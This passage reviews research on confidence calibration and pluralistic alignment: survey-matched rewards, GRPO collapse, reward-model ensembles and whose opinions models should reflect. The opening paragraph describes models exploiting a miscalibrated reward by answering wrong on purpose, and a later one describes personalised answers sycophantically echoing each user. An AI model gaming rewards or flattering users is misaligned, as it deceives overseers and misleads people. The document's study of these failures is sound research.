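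If the reward gives too much weight to calibration relative to correctness, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the calibration term. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, then earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets too.

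If "correct" meant agreeing with a randomly chosen resident, RLCR would teach the model to answer No to the question about cars every time, with 60% confidence, because "No, 60%" earns an average reward of 0.36 and "Yes, 40%" earns 0.16. The stated confidence would match the share of the public that says No, but someone who sampled only the answers would not learn that the public is divided.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) later rewarded a model for listing several distinct answers at once, each with its own confidence. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, a list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three samples from an RLCR model. However, the first diagnosis was right less often (43% of cases against 55%). On programming tasks, the first answer was right more often (48% against 27%).

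This format suits Overton pluralism because a reply could list Yes and No with the share of the public that supports each. Puri and colleagues tested it only on medicine, factual questions and code, and all of their training used known answers.

### Training that keeps minority answers

Even a reward based on a real survey can fail if the training algorithm handles it badly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests this on GlobalOpinionQA. The model answers as a random adult from a named country, and the reward depends on how well a set of its answers matches that country's survey distribution. GRPO makes the answers in a set compete by comparing them with each other, even though the reward depends on the whole set. The model collapsed onto one option within 50 steps.

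Team-GRPO, a version of GRPO that optimises the reward of the whole set of answers, reached the best possible match. According to the paper's calculations, ordinary GRPO settles at a negative score with sets of two answers, 67% of Team-GRPO's score with sets of four, and 75% with sets of eight. This shortfall may explain why GRPO reduced the spread of answers in Ziaei's experiment, even though the reward was meant to make them match the human distribution.

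Giving every reasonable answer the same reward doesn't solve the problem either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses tasks with several correct answers and finds that GRPO amplifies chance imbalances between them until a few answers have nearly all the probability. So a developer who rewarded Yes and No equally could still end up with a model that gives only one of them.

Supervised training works better on surveys. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses data from more than 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, ratings of chatbots and random draws from known distributions. Each training example describes a task and then shows several outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model is trained to predict only the outputs. It can't predict the first answer with certainty, so it does best by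 matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs. Predicting later answers trains it to adjust to the person, using their earlier answers.

They compared the new method with the base models and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, using three model families and seven datasets that were not in the training data. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The new method did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence for Gemma 3 12B was 0.077 with the new method, 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned version.

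The gain over the base models is modest, and most of the benefit comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary instruction tuning does. Sorensen and colleagues found that their models were about as capable in general as the base models and less capable than the instruction-tuned ones. Their models also often ignored specific requests, such as a limit of five words. A developer might therefore need one model for estimating opinion and another for talking to users.

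Correcting a model's output takes fewer resources than changing its weights. Kambhatla and colleagues did this with a regression fitted to a few human distributions. In the 5.2% of settings where the correction didn't help, the match to human distributions got worse by 4.1% on average. But the method corrects only the reported distribution, so further self-training would still sharpen the model's underlying distribution.

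### Reward models that disagree as people do

Much of post-training uses comparisons between replies instead of survey answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the usual single reward model with a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that score one reply higher matches the share of people who prefer that reply.

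Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A, which opposes the closure, and 40% prefer reply B, which supports it. A single reward model that always scores A higher has a squared error of $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. Two reward models, one that scores A higher with a weight of 0.6 and one that scores B higher with a weight of 0.4, have a combined error of zero. A developer can train a separate assistant on each reward model. The developer can then show users several replies, let them choose an assistant, or pick one at random according to the weights.

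Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate one can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of reward models proportional to at most $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. To see why, imagine copying the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the expected squared error is

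$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

With 25 people, the error is at most 0.01, or typically about 10 percentage points.

They also prove that an ensemble can drop extreme reward models without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak where people are most divided. They measure how extreme a reward model is by dividing its rate of disagreement with people by that of the best possible model. In one of their datasets, an average of 63% of annotators chose the more popular reply, so even the best possible model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. No model can disagree three times as often, because that would be more than 100% of the time. With a cutoff below three, the theorem allows so much loss of calibration that the guarantee is not useful.

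The experiments used up to eight reward models for each of four datasets, all trained from Llama 3 8B, with each new model fitted to the errors of the previous ones. Three datasets contained human judgements of chatbot replies or summaries, and the fourth used scores from other models. On replies to new prompts, two to four reward models together were better calibrated than any single model that chooses only one reply. Gains tapered off at around six models.

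That comparison somewhat overstates the ensemble's benefit, because an ordinary reward model can also represent a 60% preference through the gap between its scores. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has a consistent viewpoint an assistant can learn. Halpern and colleagues checked that the members ranked replies differently, including on prompts about controversial topics, but they did not train the assistants. Each additional viewpoint requires another reward model and, usually, another assistant.

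### Leaving contested questions out

If no reliable target exists, a developer can exclude contested questions from confidence training. No experiment here tests how well this works, and it could remove a lot of data. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), no answer exceeds 60% in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, so keeping only the pairs with a larger majority would discard more than half of that dataset.

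The developer also has to recognise which questions are contested. A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to this, and it gets worse once training begins. EMPO's filter, which skips questions with widely scattered answers, would preserve some of the variety in the model's answers to moral questions, but it would miss any contested question that the model answers confidently. Training on the remaining questions can also change the model's answers to the excluded ones. Khattar and colleagues found a similar effect when training on ordinary instructions made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

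Stopping early has a similar difficulty, because different questions need different stopping points. On the question about cars, every full step makes the match worse, so it is best not to train at all. Suppose 80% of the public says Yes to another question and the model starts at 55%. With $\beta = 1$, one full step takes the model to 77% and a second takes it to 90%. Stopping after the first step would be nearly ideal, but the developer needs the survey to know that. Small training sets limit damage to a model's general ability, but they don't preserve disagreement on the questions in the set.

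A model can also withhold a verdict when someone asks it a contested question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers users who want an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds some threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same reward as RLCR, so a model trained this way could serve users with different thresholds. At a threshold of 80%, a model that correctly reports 60% support for No would give no verdict and could set out both sides instead. A sharpened model that reports 97% for Yes would answer Yes. Halpern and colleagues accept neutral answers or refusals on highly contested issues, but warn that too many refusals make a model less useful and that a neutral reply can still frame an issue in a biased way.

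A developer can also use a model's confidence to choose which questions to ask people, as in the test where four human answers per country improved a model's predictions. Estimating how opinion is divided takes more work than finding the most common answer. For a question like the one about cars, a developer would need roughly 90 randomly chosen respondents to estimate support to within 10 percentage points, and about 90 more for each group of interest. Asking only about the model's least certain answers would miss its confident mistakes, which did the most damage in the arithmetic experiment, so the developer should choose some questions at random.

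### Whose answers should the model match?

Most of these remedies treat a population's answers as the target, so they can copy its prejudices too. If 70% of a country's people think that members of a religious minority should not hold public office, a model that matches them perfectly gives that answer 70% of the time. Someone also has to choose the population. In the earlier example, the model matched the city centre but not the suburbs. Calibration can't determine whether the population should include the suburbs or commuters from outside the city.

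It helps to separate reporting an opinion from voicing it. A model can accurately say that 70% of people hold the prejudiced view without recommending it. But the distinction doesn't help when a user asks what to do, or when a developer needs a single rule for deciding which replies to reward.

One reply is to rule out some answers even if a majority supports them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. By analogy, a developer could forbid a model to recommend excluding the religious minority from office, and match public opinion only on everything else. This protects people from the clearest abuses if the list of forbidden answers is right. But an appeal to rights doesn't by itself settle the question of euthanasia, where one side appeals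 to a right to life and the other to a right to decide about one's own body.

Asking the public to write the list of principles can again favor the majority's views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that when Anthropic drew up a "collective constitution" for a model with public input, it had people vote on each statement, kept the principles that a majority supported, and left out minority views.

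Another approach is deliberation, since people's first answers to a survey may not be their considered views. A random sample of the city's residents could read the traffic studies, question experts and shopkeepers, and then vote again. The model would match the second vote. This could remove prejudices that rest on factual mistakes, and people might reconsider a view after meeting those it affects. However, the organisers still choose the participants, the experts and the reading material. The participants may also end up as divided as before, and their conclusions may no longer represent residents who didn't take part. Repeating this for thousands of questions would be expensive.

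Adapting to each user seems to avoid the choice of a population, but it creates another problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes this problem as the difference between a model's answers across all users and its answers to one user who has stated a view. Suppose the model says Yes to the 40% of residents who favour closing the centre and No to the 60% who oppose it. Its answers match the split in public opinion exactly, but nobody hears a reason to reconsider. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise warns that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

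Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, so that users choose among a few shared viewpoints instead of each having a private one. This limits how closely an assistant can echo any one person, but a user can still pick the viewpoint nearest their own and never consult the others.
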